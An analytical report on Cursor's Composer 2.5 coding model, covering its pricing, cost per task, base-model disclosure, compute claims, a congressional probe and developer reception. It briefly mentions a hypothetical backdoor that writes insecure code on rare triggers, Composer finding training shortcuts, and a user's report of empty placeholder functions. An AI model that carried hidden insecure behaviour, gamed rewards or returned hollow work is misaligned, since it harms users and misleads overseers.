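The Composer 2.5 prices come from Cursor's documentation page, *Composer 2.5*, and the Composer 2 prices come from Toyama's *Cursor Composer 2* (2026). The launch-day input and output prices for Opus come from Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026), and the cached price comes from Cursor's *Models & Pricing*.

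Fast is the default, so a developer who never changes the setting pays six times the headline price for fresh input and output. Composer 2 also defaulted to Fast, but its Fast input and output prices were half those of Composer 2.5. Composer 1.5 cost $3.50 for input and $17.50 for output, according to Data Phoenix. The default price therefore fell by more than half with Composer 2, then doubled with Composer 2.5, which left it 14% below Composer 1.5's price. Cursor's statement that the base price stayed the same is true only of the standard variant.

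The claim that Composer 2.5 costs a tenth as much as Opus 4.7 also applies only to the standard variant's uncached input and output. The Fast variant costs 60% as much as Opus for those tokens and the same for cached ones. Cursor instead compares Fast with other companies' fast tiers, which is fair for people who need the speed. In November 2026, Cursor listed the fast mode of Opus 4.7 at $30 for input and $150 for output, ten times the price of Composer 2.5 Fast.

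### One session in numbers

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and works for 40 turns, writing 400 tokens per turn. Each turn after the first adds 1,000 tokens of input, including the agent's last message and the output of its commands. Fresh input totals 59,000 tokens, but the agent also resends the previous context with each new turn, which adds 1,521,000 cached tokens.

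| | Tokens | Composer 2.5, standard | Composer 2.5, Fast | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 59,000 | $0.03 | $0.18 | $0.37 |
| Cached input | 1,521,000 | $0.30 | $0.76 | $0.76 |
| Output | 16,000 | $0.04 | $0.24 | $0.40 |
| Total | 1,596,000 | $0.37 | $1.18 | $1.53 |

(The Opus column uses $6.25 per million for fresh input, because Anthropic charges extra for text it saves in the cache.)

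For the same token usage, Opus costs about four times as much as Composer 2.5's standard variant and only 30% more than its Fast variant. Cached input makes up most of the bill, and its price differs least between the models. In a cost guide, Digital Applied (2026) instead modeled a task with 100,000 input tokens, 20,000 output tokens and no caching, which came to $0.10 for Composer and $1.00 for Opus. The full tenfold difference appears only when no input is cached.

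Real sessions reuse somewhat less text than this example, in which 96% of the input comes from the cache. In a month of Toyama's use of Composer 2, the share was 88% over 73 requests on standard and 78% over 25 requests on Fast. If 88% of the input above came from the cache, the session would cost $0.41 on standard and $1.50 on Fast. Cache misses raise the price more on Fast because its fresh input costs six times as much as its cached input, compared with 2.5 times on standard.

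Toyama also describes a fault in March and April 2026 that stopped caching on the standard variant of Composer 2. Some users found that switching to Fast lowered their bills, because caching still worked there. Cursor fixed the fault in early April.

Cost per task depends as much on the number of tokens used as on their price. Digital Applied notes that Opus 4.7 can need up to 35% more tokens than Opus 4.6 for the same text.

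### Two measurements of cost per task

Cursor and Artificial Analysis have both published average costs per task:

| | Cursor, on CursorBench 3.1 | Artificial Analysis, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.55 (variant not stated) | $0.07 standard, $0.44 Fast |
| Opus 4.7, max | $11.02 | $4.10 |
| Opus 4.7, extra high (its default) | $7.11 | – |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | $4.37 | $4.82 |

According to Cursor, Opus 4.7 at max effort cost 20 times as much as Composer 2.5, and Opus at its default setting cost 13 times as much. Artificial Analysis found that Opus at max effort cost about 60 times as much as the standard variant of Composer 2.5 and 9 times as much as the Fast variant.

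Cursor doesn't say which variant it priced, but it probably used the standard price, even though its $0.55 is close to the $0.44 that Artificial Analysis gives for Fast. Cursor gives nearly the same cost for Composer 2, $0.56, and the two models used similar numbers of tokens and steps. Their standard prices are identical, but Composer 2.5's Fast prices are 43% to 100% higher than Composer 2's, so at Fast prices Composer 2.5 should have cost clearly more.

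If Cursor used the standard price, Composer 2.5's written output accounts for only $0.04 of the $0.55. The remaining $0.51 would pay for about two million input tokens, most of them cached. That is 50,000 to 60,000 tokens for each of the 37 steps, which is plausible for an agent working across several files.

The tasks also differ in length, which may partly explain why Opus at max cost 2.7 times as much on CursorBench as in the Artificial Analysis tests. But GPT-5.5 cost slightly less on CursorBench, so task length alone is unlikely to explain why Cursor's figure for Composer is eight times the $0.07 from Artificial Analysis.

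Caching is the more likely reason. Amplifying lists 1.4 million tokens per task for standard and 1.6 million for Fast in these tests. Even if all of them had been cached, they would have cost $0.28 and $0.80 at Cursor's prices, well above the published $0.07 and $0.44. The figures for Opus 4.7 at medium effort are consistent, since its 1.5 million tokens would cost at least $0.75 and Artificial Analysis reports $1.47.

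Artificial Analysis may have counted Composer's cached tokens as free or nearly free. That would also explain why it found that Fast cost about six times as much per task. Fast costs six times as much for fresh input and output but only 2.5 times as much for cached input, so a session that mostly reuses text should cost around three times as much on Fast.

Artificial Analysis doesn't describe any such exception for Composer. According to its *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, costs include cached input at the discounted price "where applicable". Opus at max effort cost at most 15 times as much as standard Composer and at most 5 times as much as Fast, unless the totals contain tokens that Cursor doesn't bill for. In November, Artificial Analysis began using live measurements of how often each model's text comes from the cache.

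### Paying for speed

In the May tests, Fast averaged 6.7 minutes per task, 28% less than standard's 9.3. These times cover the agent's whole run, including shell commands and tests, which a faster model can't speed up.

The worked session costs $0.81 more on Fast. If Fast saves 2.6 minutes, each minute saved costs about 31 cents. That is cheap for a professional programmer who is waiting for the result, but wasted money if the agent is working in the background. Cursor recommends Fast for interactive sessions. Other models can also give quick results. Artificial Analysis measured 5.8 minutes for Opus 4.7 at medium effort in Claude Code and 6.2 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort in Cursor's command-line tool.

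### How subscriptions change the sum

Most individual developers pay Cursor a monthly fee that includes some usage. When Composer 2.5 launched, the main plans cost $20, $60 and $200 a month. Subscribers pay nothing extra until the included usage runs out, and after that Cursor charges list prices. Cursor doubled the included usage for the first week after the launch.

Amplifying calculates that the $20 plan would pay for 286 tasks at list prices, assuming $0.07 per task. At Cursor's own figure of $0.55, it would pay for only 36. But subscribers may get far more Composer usage than their fee would buy at list prices. In CodeJam's *How much is Composer 2.5 subsidized in Cursor?*, one developer estimated that a month on the $20 plan included about $200 worth of Composer usage, mostly on the standard variant. The developer advised heavy users to buy a second subscription before paying for extra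 usage. The estimate is based on one person's experience, and Cursor doesn't publish the size of the allowance.

In June 2026, Cursor gave every seat on its Teams plan a separate allowance for Composer and for Auto, the mode in which Cursor picks the model. It also added a $120 seat with five times the usage of the $40 seat. Cursor's *Improvements to Teams Pricing* (2026) predicted that the Composer allowance on the $120 seat would cover a month of heavy use for 99% of users. When a customer asked for exact figures in the forum thread *How much third-party API allowance does the Team plan include?*, the reply referred them to the usage dashboard instead.

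A larger change came on 12 October, when Cursor's owner introduced a joint subscription for Grok, Cursor and X. *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the old and new plans. New customers pay $8 to $200 a month and get a weekly allowance that covers only Composer 2.5 and the Grok models. Claude is available from the $30 plan upward, billed at list price from the first request. Existing subscribers can keep their old plans, which include some usage of other companies' models. Fast is off on the $8 plan, so subscribers get the standard variant by default.

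Team and enterprise customers on the new plans also pay a surcharge of $0.25 per million tokens, including cached tokens, on many outside models. This would add $0.40 to the $1.53 for Opus in the session above. Composer 2.5 is exempt, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*. A new customer is therefore often choosing between a Composer session that the subscription covers and an Opus session that costs one or two dollars.

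Outside subscriptions, Composer 2.5's price advantage has shrunk. Its list prices were the same in November as at launch, but rivals had become cheaper. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 then cost $2 for input, $10 for output and $0.10 for cached input, which was half standard Composer's price for cached input. The session above would cost about $0.46 on Sonnet 5.5, compared with $0.37 on standard Composer and $1.18 on Fast. The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and standard Composer may be larger in practice, since the previous Sonnet wrote nearly twice as many tokens as Composer on CursorBench even at medium effort. The session would cost $0.97 on Grok 4.7, which Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, so a developer who leaves Composer on Fast pays more than they would for Cursor's newer model.

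### Why it is cheap

Composer 2.5 uses only 32 billion parameters per token, which keeps the computing cost down. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, uses the same number and costs $0.60 per million input tokens, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about software companies. Composer's standard price is close to that, at $0.50, so Cursor can probably charge it without a large subsidy. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price difference between those models and Composer comes from size and how much from profit margins.

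Cassano argues that a model devoted to coding can match a bigger general one. This helps explain the cost only indirectly, because Cursor didn't make Kimi smaller. Its training let developers use the model for work they might otherwise have given to a more expensive one.

Composer also does less work per task than Opus at high effort, and Cursor's table can be used to roughly separate this effect from that of token price. At low effort, Opus 4.7 wrote slightly fewer tokens than Composer and took eight fewer steps, yet cost $1.87 per task, 3.4 times as much, mostly because of its higher token price. Going from low to max effort raised the cost of Opus another sixfold, to $11.02, because it wrote more and took more steps. The extra work accounts for more of the 20-fold cost difference between Opus at max effort and Composer than token price does. But Opus needed that extra work to match Composer's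 score. GPT-5.5 at high effort came close to Composer's score with a similar number of tokens, and cost $3.59 per task.

Cursor also avoids paying a competitor's retail price when a customer uses Composer, though it may pay Moonshot or Fireworks AI under their commercial partnership. The companies have not published the terms.

The evidence that Cursor subsidizes usage is stronger for its subscriptions than for its list prices. The Information reported that Cursor's gross margin, which was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, had only recently turned positive. The Next Web (2026) credited the improvement to Composer and to cheaper outside models. The Information also named Cursor among the startups that count part of the cost of running models as marketing, which makes the gross margin look better. According to Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, large business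 accounts were profitable by April, while individual developers' accounts still lost money.

These figures cover the whole company and predate Composer 2.5, so they can't show whether Cursor makes or loses money on the model. They are consistent with CodeJam's estimate of a generous allowance on the $20 plan. But a subscriber who uses only part of that allowance may still be profitable, and Cursor's cost of running the model could be well below its list price.

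## What Cursor disclosed about the training and what it left out

When Cursor announced Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, it credited continued pretraining for the higher scores but didn't name the base model, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) notes.

A developer called Fynn worked out within hours that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests and can display them, and found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". Fynn concluded on X that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which left out the continued pretraining. The post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, and it soon did the same for Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi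 employees with exposing the connection, though both accounts may be true.

Lee Robinson of Cursor quickly confirmed the finding. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time.

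Sanger also said that Kimi did best in Cursor's "perplexity-based evals", which test how well a model predicts text. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't fully support this, since DeepSeek V3.2 predicted Cursor's own code better than Kimi did. Sanger may have meant other tests.

Cursor hasn't explained why it left Kimi out. The Decoder suspects that it didn't want to admit that it couldn't build its own frontier model. VentureBeat points to Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion as an AI research company, and to the sensitivity of using a Chinese base model. These are guesses, but Cursor had avoided naming a base model before. Rush sidestepped the question about Composer 1, though he flatly denied a rumor that the Cheetah prototype came from xAI's Grok (Willison, 2025).

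### What Kimi's license requires

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, but added one condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface. The condition also covers products that use a model derived from Kimi. A commenter quotes the clause in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a discussion of the release. Moonshot introduced the condition with Kimi K2 in July 2025, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

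Cursor's annualized revenue was more than $2 billion in February 2026, or about $167 million a month, eight times the revenue limit. By June the annualized figure was near $2.6 billion, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026).

Under the public license, Cursor should have shown Kimi's name in its editor, and a line in a blog post would not have been enough. But Moonshot can agree different terms with a customer, and its statement suggests that it had done so, either directly or through Fireworks. Moonshot also congratulated Cursor, though it would have had the right to complain about a breach. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first, but that its use of the model was commercially licensed. The companies haven't published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor complied with them.

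Cursor kept Sanger's promise two months later, when it stated in one sentence of the Composer 2.5 launch post that it had used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as before. Cursor repeats this on its product page.

### The claim about 85% of the compute

The product page also has a chart that divides the compute behind Composer 2.5 among Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and "Composer training and RL". Cursor puts its own share at 85% in the caption. AI Insight Log, in *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, gives the other two shares as 7.5% each.

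The total therefore includes Moonshot's work as well as Cursor's. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* describes the figure as 85% of "the compute budget", which could suggest that Cursor used the other 15% for something else.

Cursor gives no units, no absolute amount and no method. Unless Moonshot supplied its own figures, Cursor must have estimated them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 32 billion active parameters, and the token counts from *Kimi K2* and *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot's two main runs come to:

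Kimi K2: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Kimi K2.5: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The two are nearly equal, as in the chart, so Cursor may have made a similar calculation. If together they make up 15% of the total, Cursor's own share would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Cursor doesn't say which uses of compute it counted as its own training in the 85% figure. RL uses compute to generate and score rollouts as well as to update the model, and Cursor also needed compute to create synthetic tasks. It also doesn't say whether the figure includes any of Composer 2's training.

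Cursor's share of the compute also depends on the unit used to measure it. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, but GPUs generate text at well below their top speed. Measuring in GPU hours instead of operations would therefore increase RL's share, and with it Cursor's.

For Composer 2, Robinson had put the base model's share of the compute at about a quarter. (The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, but both VentureBeat and eWeek give it as compute.) If Cursor counted the same way both times, the two claims can be combined:

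| Compute, with Moonshot's set to 1 | Moonshot | Cursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

On these figures, Cursor used roughly twice as much compute for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, a much smaller increase than "25 times as many synthetic tasks" might suggest. Composer 2 may simply have been trained on few synthetic tasks.

### Why compute doesn't measure capability

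AI Insight Log concluded from the chart that most of Composer 2.5's capabilities come from Cursor's training, but a share of compute can't show that, even if the 85% figure is exactly right. Compute measures how much arithmetic a company did, including arithmetic that taught the model very little. If Cursor's training had been half as efficient, Cursor would have needed twice the compute to produce the same model, and its share would have been 92%.

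Pretraining also gets much more information than RL from the same amount of compute, because every token in the text provides a correction, while the main reward in RL is one number for a whole rollout.

RL also depends on earlier training. An untrained model would have failed every task and learned nothing from RL, however much compute Cursor used, so most of the 85% was useful only because of the 15% from Moonshot.

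Test scores are more informative, though still indirect:

| Test, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 31.9 | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench 3, so Cursor did far more than put a new name on Moonshot's model. But Kimi already had half of Composer 2.5's score on CursorBench 3.1, and more than four-fifths of it on SWE-bench Multilingual. (These fractions aren't shares of capability either, because the last tasks a model learns to solve are usually the hardest.)

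The gain was largest on the test most like Cursor's training, and some of it probably came from learning to use Cursor's tools. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is less certain because Moonshot reported a higher score for Kimi, and Composer 2.5's score dropped in the strict harness.

### The million H100s belong to a later model

The "10x more total compute" and the "million H100-equivalents" in the launch post refer to the larger model that Cursor was training with SpaceXAI, not to Composer 2.5. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip until 2024, and companies use it as a unit for comparing clusters of different chips. The million figure is the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center.

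Some readers have taken all this to be about Composer 2.5. The business site Pulse 2.0, for example, wrote that Cursor had developed Composer 2.5's training in partnership with SpaceXAI, and mentioned the larger model in the same sentence.

The million H100 equivalents are the data center's total capacity, not the amount used in one training run, even for the later model. Moon reported that Grok 4.5, the first product of the joint training, used tens of thousands of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Each is worth several H100s, so together they probably equal well under a million.

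SpaceXAI appears to have supplied some of the compute for training Composer 2.5. In April, Cursor said that a shortage of compute had been holding back its training and that it would start using SpaceXAI's Colossus infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Business Insider report from the same month that SpaceX planned to lend Cursor tens of thousands of GPUs to train Composer 2.5. When the model came out, Elon Musk wrote on X that Cursor had "partially trained" it on Colossus 2, according to AI Insight Log.

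Musk had a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim fits the timing. *Cursor Is Developing an AI Agent to Compete With Claude Cowork* also dates the start of Cursor's lease to April, two and a half to seven weeks before the launch. At a sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 20,000 GPUs could do the estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 19 days. So the reported cluster could have handled much of the training, though nothing shows how much it did.

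Cursor itself has not named any hardware for Composer 2.5. For Composer 2, it named the type of GPU and said the production training job used GPUs in three regions.

### Concerns about a Chinese base model

On 29 April 2026, less than three weeks before Composer 2.5 came out, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives opened a joint investigation into Anysphere and Airbnb over their use of Chinese models. They were John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Committee on Homeland Security. The letter to Anysphere focused on Composer 2, according to *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the chairmen asked both companies why they had chosen these models and what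 contact they had had with Chinese suppliers.

Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could pass data from Anysphere to their government. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence. This worry applies mainly to models that a Chinese company runs on its own servers. Anyone can download Kimi's weights, and Cursor used the model through Fireworks, an American company, so Moonshot wouldn't need to see any customer's code.

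The chairmen's concern about hidden vulnerabilities is harder to dismiss, because a developer could in principle train a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and later training might not remove the behavior. The announcement cites no such flaw in Kimi or Composer, and Cursor has published no test for one.

They also raised distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a competitor's model. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Those figures cover all three companies, and the accusation doesn't establish that any of the exchanges were used to train Kimi K2.5. If they were, some of Composer's ability would come from Claude.

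Cursor had few alternatives of similar size outside China. VentureBeat notes that Meta had repeatedly delayed its largest Llama 4 model, that Google's open Gemma 3 models stopped at 27 billion parameters, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. The chairmen later acknowledged in a letter from 31 July, the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that Chinese open models can offer American companies good performance at lower cost.

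VentureBeat and eWeek advised business customers to ask where a supplier's model comes from, but neither named a customer that had objected to Kimi.

### What Cursor has not published

Naming the base model settled the main complaint from March. In other respects, Cursor disclosed less about Composer 2.5 than about Composer 2:

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Left out at launch, named afterwards | Named at launch |
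| Pretraining data | A large mix, mostly code | Not described |
| RL tasks | Chart of task types | 25 times as many synthetic tasks, no total |
| Model that generated the tasks | Not named | Not named |
| Controlled experiments | A few, some on smaller models | None |
| Technical report | Yes | No |
| Weights | Not released | Not released |
| Safety evaluation or system card | None | None |

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't check whether it contained solutions to public benchmark tasks. Cursor later gave a rough quantity for Grok 4.5, whose training included "trillions of tokens" of Cursor data on how developers and agents work with code.

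The missing ablations matter most for judging Cursor's methods, because Cursor changed the optimizer, the tasks, the feedback and the amount of training at once.

Cursor is allowed to keep the weights private. The MIT license doesn't require a company to release a model derived from someone else's, and Moonshot's added condition concerns only the name.

Cursor's launch post and product page for Composer 2.5 include no safety results and no system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's risks and how it tested for them. Cursor's behavior tests for Composer 2 didn't cover whether the model would help write malware or obey hostile instructions hidden in a file. When Cursor ran Terminal-Bench, it noted that OpenAI's safety filters had refused five of GPT-5.4's tasks, but it reported no refusals or safety tests for Composer. Cursor did announce new safeguards with Grok 4.5 to match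 that model's cybersecurity abilities.

There are reasonable replies to much of this criticism. Cursor competes with far richer companies that also keep their training data private, and its methods for generating tasks are probably among its most valuable secrets. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* is also unusually open for a commercial model, describing number formats that made training fail, service outages during the run and unwanted behaviors the model learned. Cursor also volunteered that Composer 2.5 had found shortcuts in training and, later, that its benchmark scores dropped sharply under stricter conditions.

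Given this record, it is hard to argue that Cursor hides everything unflattering. But commercial secrecy excuses some of the gaps better than others. A competitor could learn a lot from the task generator or the training data, but very little from the number of synthetic tasks or the method behind the 85%. Safety results would tell a competitor even less, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish them for their own models.

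## How developers received it and what became of it

Developers liked Composer 2.5 for its speed and low price, and those who had used Composer 2 mostly found the new model clearly better. They disagreed about whether it could replace Opus or GPT-5.5. Many of the most negative reports came from people who had given it large or subtle tasks.

Cursor's product page quotes five people at technology companies, as well as Artificial Analysis, which ranked Composer 2.5 third in May. Among them, Kyle Cesmat, an engineering manager at Coinbase, calls it the most cost-competitive model at the frontier. Ibragim Badertdinov, a machine-learning engineer at Nebius, says it is about eight times cheaper than Claude Code and Codex. Morgan Linton, the chief technology officer of Bold Metrics, thinks it plans better than Opus 4.7. Will Newton, a product designer at Amplitude, was delighted with it after about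 three hours.

Cursor picked these quotes, and none of them describes a particular task. They show little more than that some professionals were impressed early on. In early December the page still showed the third-place ranking, although Artificial Analysis had by then replaced or revised all three tests it was based on.

Cursor also opened a forum thread, *Share your Thoughts on Composer 2.5!*, and asked especially for feedback on communication, effort calibration and tool use. Cursor did not choose the comments, so they are a better guide to users' experiences than selected comments would be. They are still anecdotes from people who cared enough to post, mostly Cursor's own customers.

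### What users praised and criticized

One user who had been spending $1,000 to $2,000 a month on GPT-5.5 and Opus now got almost the same results from Composer's Fast variant for $200. Another did about 80% of their work with Composer 2.5, including fixing bugs, building features from tickets, and turning designs into code. When one of Composer's plans failed, this user had GPT-5.5 repair it and then had Composer carry it out. Most people who mentioned speed were pleased, though one early user got only about five tokens per second from Fast and found it barely usable.

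Several people noticed the change in communication style. One had found Composer 2 dry and sometimes antagonistic, and thought Composer 2.5 was better. Another no longer had to switch to Claude for the conversational parts of a project. But a third complained that once the context passed 40,000 tokens, they had to remind the model of the original request at every turn.

The most common complaint was that Composer 2.5 started work after too little reasoning. In Cursor's thread, a developer described a security flaw that let users change a product's price data. Composer wrote more than 500 lines of code, which the developer called a mess. Opus 4.6, given the same prompt, spent a long time reasoning and fixed the flaw in about ten lines.

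Another user said that the model had a good process, analyzing the problem first and checking its changes afterwards, but made beginner's mistakes such as writing "n+1 queries", where a program fetches a list from a database with one query and then sends another query for each item. This works in a small test but becomes very slow with real data.

One user reported sending the same complex engineering request three times and getting short, generic answers. The fourth attempt produced a thorough answer, though the only changes to the prompt were phrases like "please think harder". A model that calibrates its effort well should have recognized a hard request without being told, but this is only one case.

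Opinion was just as divided on Product Hunt, a site where people comment on new products. One commenter no longer saw a need for Opus or GPT-5.5. Another had used Composer 2.5 that morning and said it didn't compare well with Opus 4.7 or Sonnet.

### Long tasks in practice

Cursor promoted Composer 2.5 mainly for long tasks, claiming on its product page that the model stays on its goal through hundreds of tool calls. Users had mixed experiences. A developer on Product Hunt built a system for creating, scheduling and posting social media content in a week and reported that Composer stayed coherent across more than 15 files.

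The most detailed report, in Cursor's thread, was less favorable. A developer asked Composer to merge a fitness program's two separate ways of generating a workout into one that served both a nightly job and an interactive coach. The refactor involved about 3,000 lines of code. The first version appeared to work, but the developer and Bugbot, Cursor's automatic code reviewer, then needed about 50 more commits (saved changes) to clean it up.

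Composer designed the normal path through the program well. Most of the bugs were in error handling or where data passed from one part to another. It often fixed a mistake in one place and left the same mistake elsewhere, and one small edit cancelled out a performance improvement. Type checks and simple tests missed these bugs. Composer learned largely from automatic rewards, so if Cursor's training tests had similar gaps, training would have done little to discourage them.

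A different user rated Composer's attention to detail at 95% of Opus 4.7's but would never leave it unattended, because a single mistake could waste hours of work. This user felt that a glance was enough with Opus or GPT. The difference matters on long jobs, where paying a programmer to watch Composer offsets its low price.

Others found that quality varied from day to day. In Cursor's thread, one user said Composer routinely finished tasks at the first attempt for several days. Then it answered a detailed specification with two empty placeholder functions, and later rebuilt part of the user's app in a way that ignored the existing architecture. Two others reported a similar decline, and someone replied asking for examples to investigate.

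Nobody in the thread established a cause. Cursor could have changed the model or the harness, and if it was using real-time RL on Composer 2.5, the weights could have changed several times a day. But the model's output is partly random, which also produces runs of good and bad results, and these users were not repeating the same tasks.

### Building SQLite with a swarm

Cursor ran a much larger test of long-running work in July. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how swarms of agents built a version of SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. Composer 2.5 took part only as a worker under a stronger model.

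In the swarm, planner agents divided the goal into smaller and smaller pieces, and worker agents wrote the code for each piece. Lin explains this design by saying that a single agent on a long job has to keep track of both the overall goal and the immediate detail, and tends to lose one or the other. A planner's context never fills up with code, and a worker can use all of its context on one narrow piece.

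According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the agents received SQLite's 835-page manual but not its source code, its tests, a working copy or internet access. Cursor scored the results with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers, which it had not told the agents about.

Cursor compared its new swarm with an older one, using four model mixes. After four hours, the new swarm passed 73% to 85% of the tests and the old one 11% to 77%. The new swarm eventually reached 100% with all four mixes. Cursor also gave costs for Opus and Fable working alone:

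| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

The fairest comparisons keep the planner the same. Replacing Opus workers with Composer cut the cost by 74% when Opus did the planning, and replacing Fable workers with Composer cut it by 89% when Fable did. Lin reports similar quality from every combination.

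The choice of planner still affected the cost. Fable used fewer tokens than Opus for planning, but its Composer workers needed far more tokens to finish, so the whole run was more expensive.

GPT-5.5's workers cost $9,373, 23 times the $411 for Composer's workers under Opus. The Decoder attributes the difference almost entirely to price, but its own token counts suggest that token use also mattered. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, and the run with Opus and Composer used 2.6 billion. Workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so GPT-5.5's workers must have used at least roughly four times as many as Composer's. The difference in price per token therefore explains a factor of six at most. Opus's planning may account for some of the token savings, and the experiment can't separate its contribution from Composer's.

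Better coordination also made a large difference with the same models. With Grok 4.5, agents in the old swarm produced more than 70,000 conflicts in two hours by editing the same files, while the new swarm stayed below 1,000. For the new swarm, Cursor built its own version control system, had planners record their decisions in shared documents, and had a neutral agent settle conflicts. With Opus and Composer, the finished engine shrank from 19,013 lines of code to 4,645, and the score rose from 97% to 100%.

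The result is good evidence that Composer 2.5 can do most of the work on a big project when a stronger model divides it up. It provides much less evidence about whether Composer can sustain a long task, because the workers in this design don't have to. Cursor reported no run in which Composer planned or worked alone. It also tried no other cheap model as a worker under Opus or Fable, so Composer may not have been the best choice for that job. Still, several forum users had settled on the same division of labor, with Opus or GPT planning and Composer writing the code.

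*Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) reports that quite a few people read too much into the experiment and believed AI had successfully rewritten the database. Sqllogictest checks whether queries return the right answers, but not whether a database keeps its data when the power fails, which is a large part of what people rely on SQLite for. The models had probably also seen SQLite's public source code in training, and withholding it during the test can't undo that.

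*Cursor Agent Swarms* raises further doubts. Cursor was testing its own model and tried only some of the possible combinations. It checked the code by hand and found no shortcuts written for the tests, but did no deeper analysis. Few software projects come with millions of ready-made test cases. In the fitness refactor, which didn't have them, ordinary tests missed most of Composer's mistakes.

### Can a specialist keep up?

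The best case for Composer 2.5 in the trade press was *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, published in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch. The article objects to treating the model and the harness as rival sources of improvement. Cursor trained the model inside its harness, so users get the strengths of both. The article argues that Cursor needs a model that solves programmers' problems quickly and cheaply, not one that is good at everything, and that its success shows there is still room for specialists.

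That was a fair reading in the weeks after the launch, when only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked higher on the Coding Agent Index. But on 8 July, 51 days after Composer 2.5, Cursor released a more general model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI. According to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor had trained Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist but deliberately kept the data for Grok 4.5 broad, with research papers, science problems and other office work as well as code.

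Grok 4.5 then scored 64 on the same coding index, compared with 38 for Composer 2.5. This is strong evidence that specialization alone couldn't keep Composer near the front. But Grok 4.5 is also larger and has a different base and newer training, so its higher score isn't evidence that breadth makes a model better at coding. A specialist of the same size might have scored even higher.

The other half of The Batch's argument, low cost, has also become weaker. Cursor's price list of late November includes general models that cost much less than Composer 2.5:

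| Price per million tokens | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, standard | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 input tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The 40-turn session that costs $0.37 on standard Composer would cost about $0.05 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $0.03 on Haiku 5.5 if it used the same number of tokens, though Haiku's prices rise fivefold for longer inputs. A developer therefore no longer needs a specialized coding model to get a low token price. These prices don't show whether either model can do the same work, and a subscription covers Composer but not the other two.

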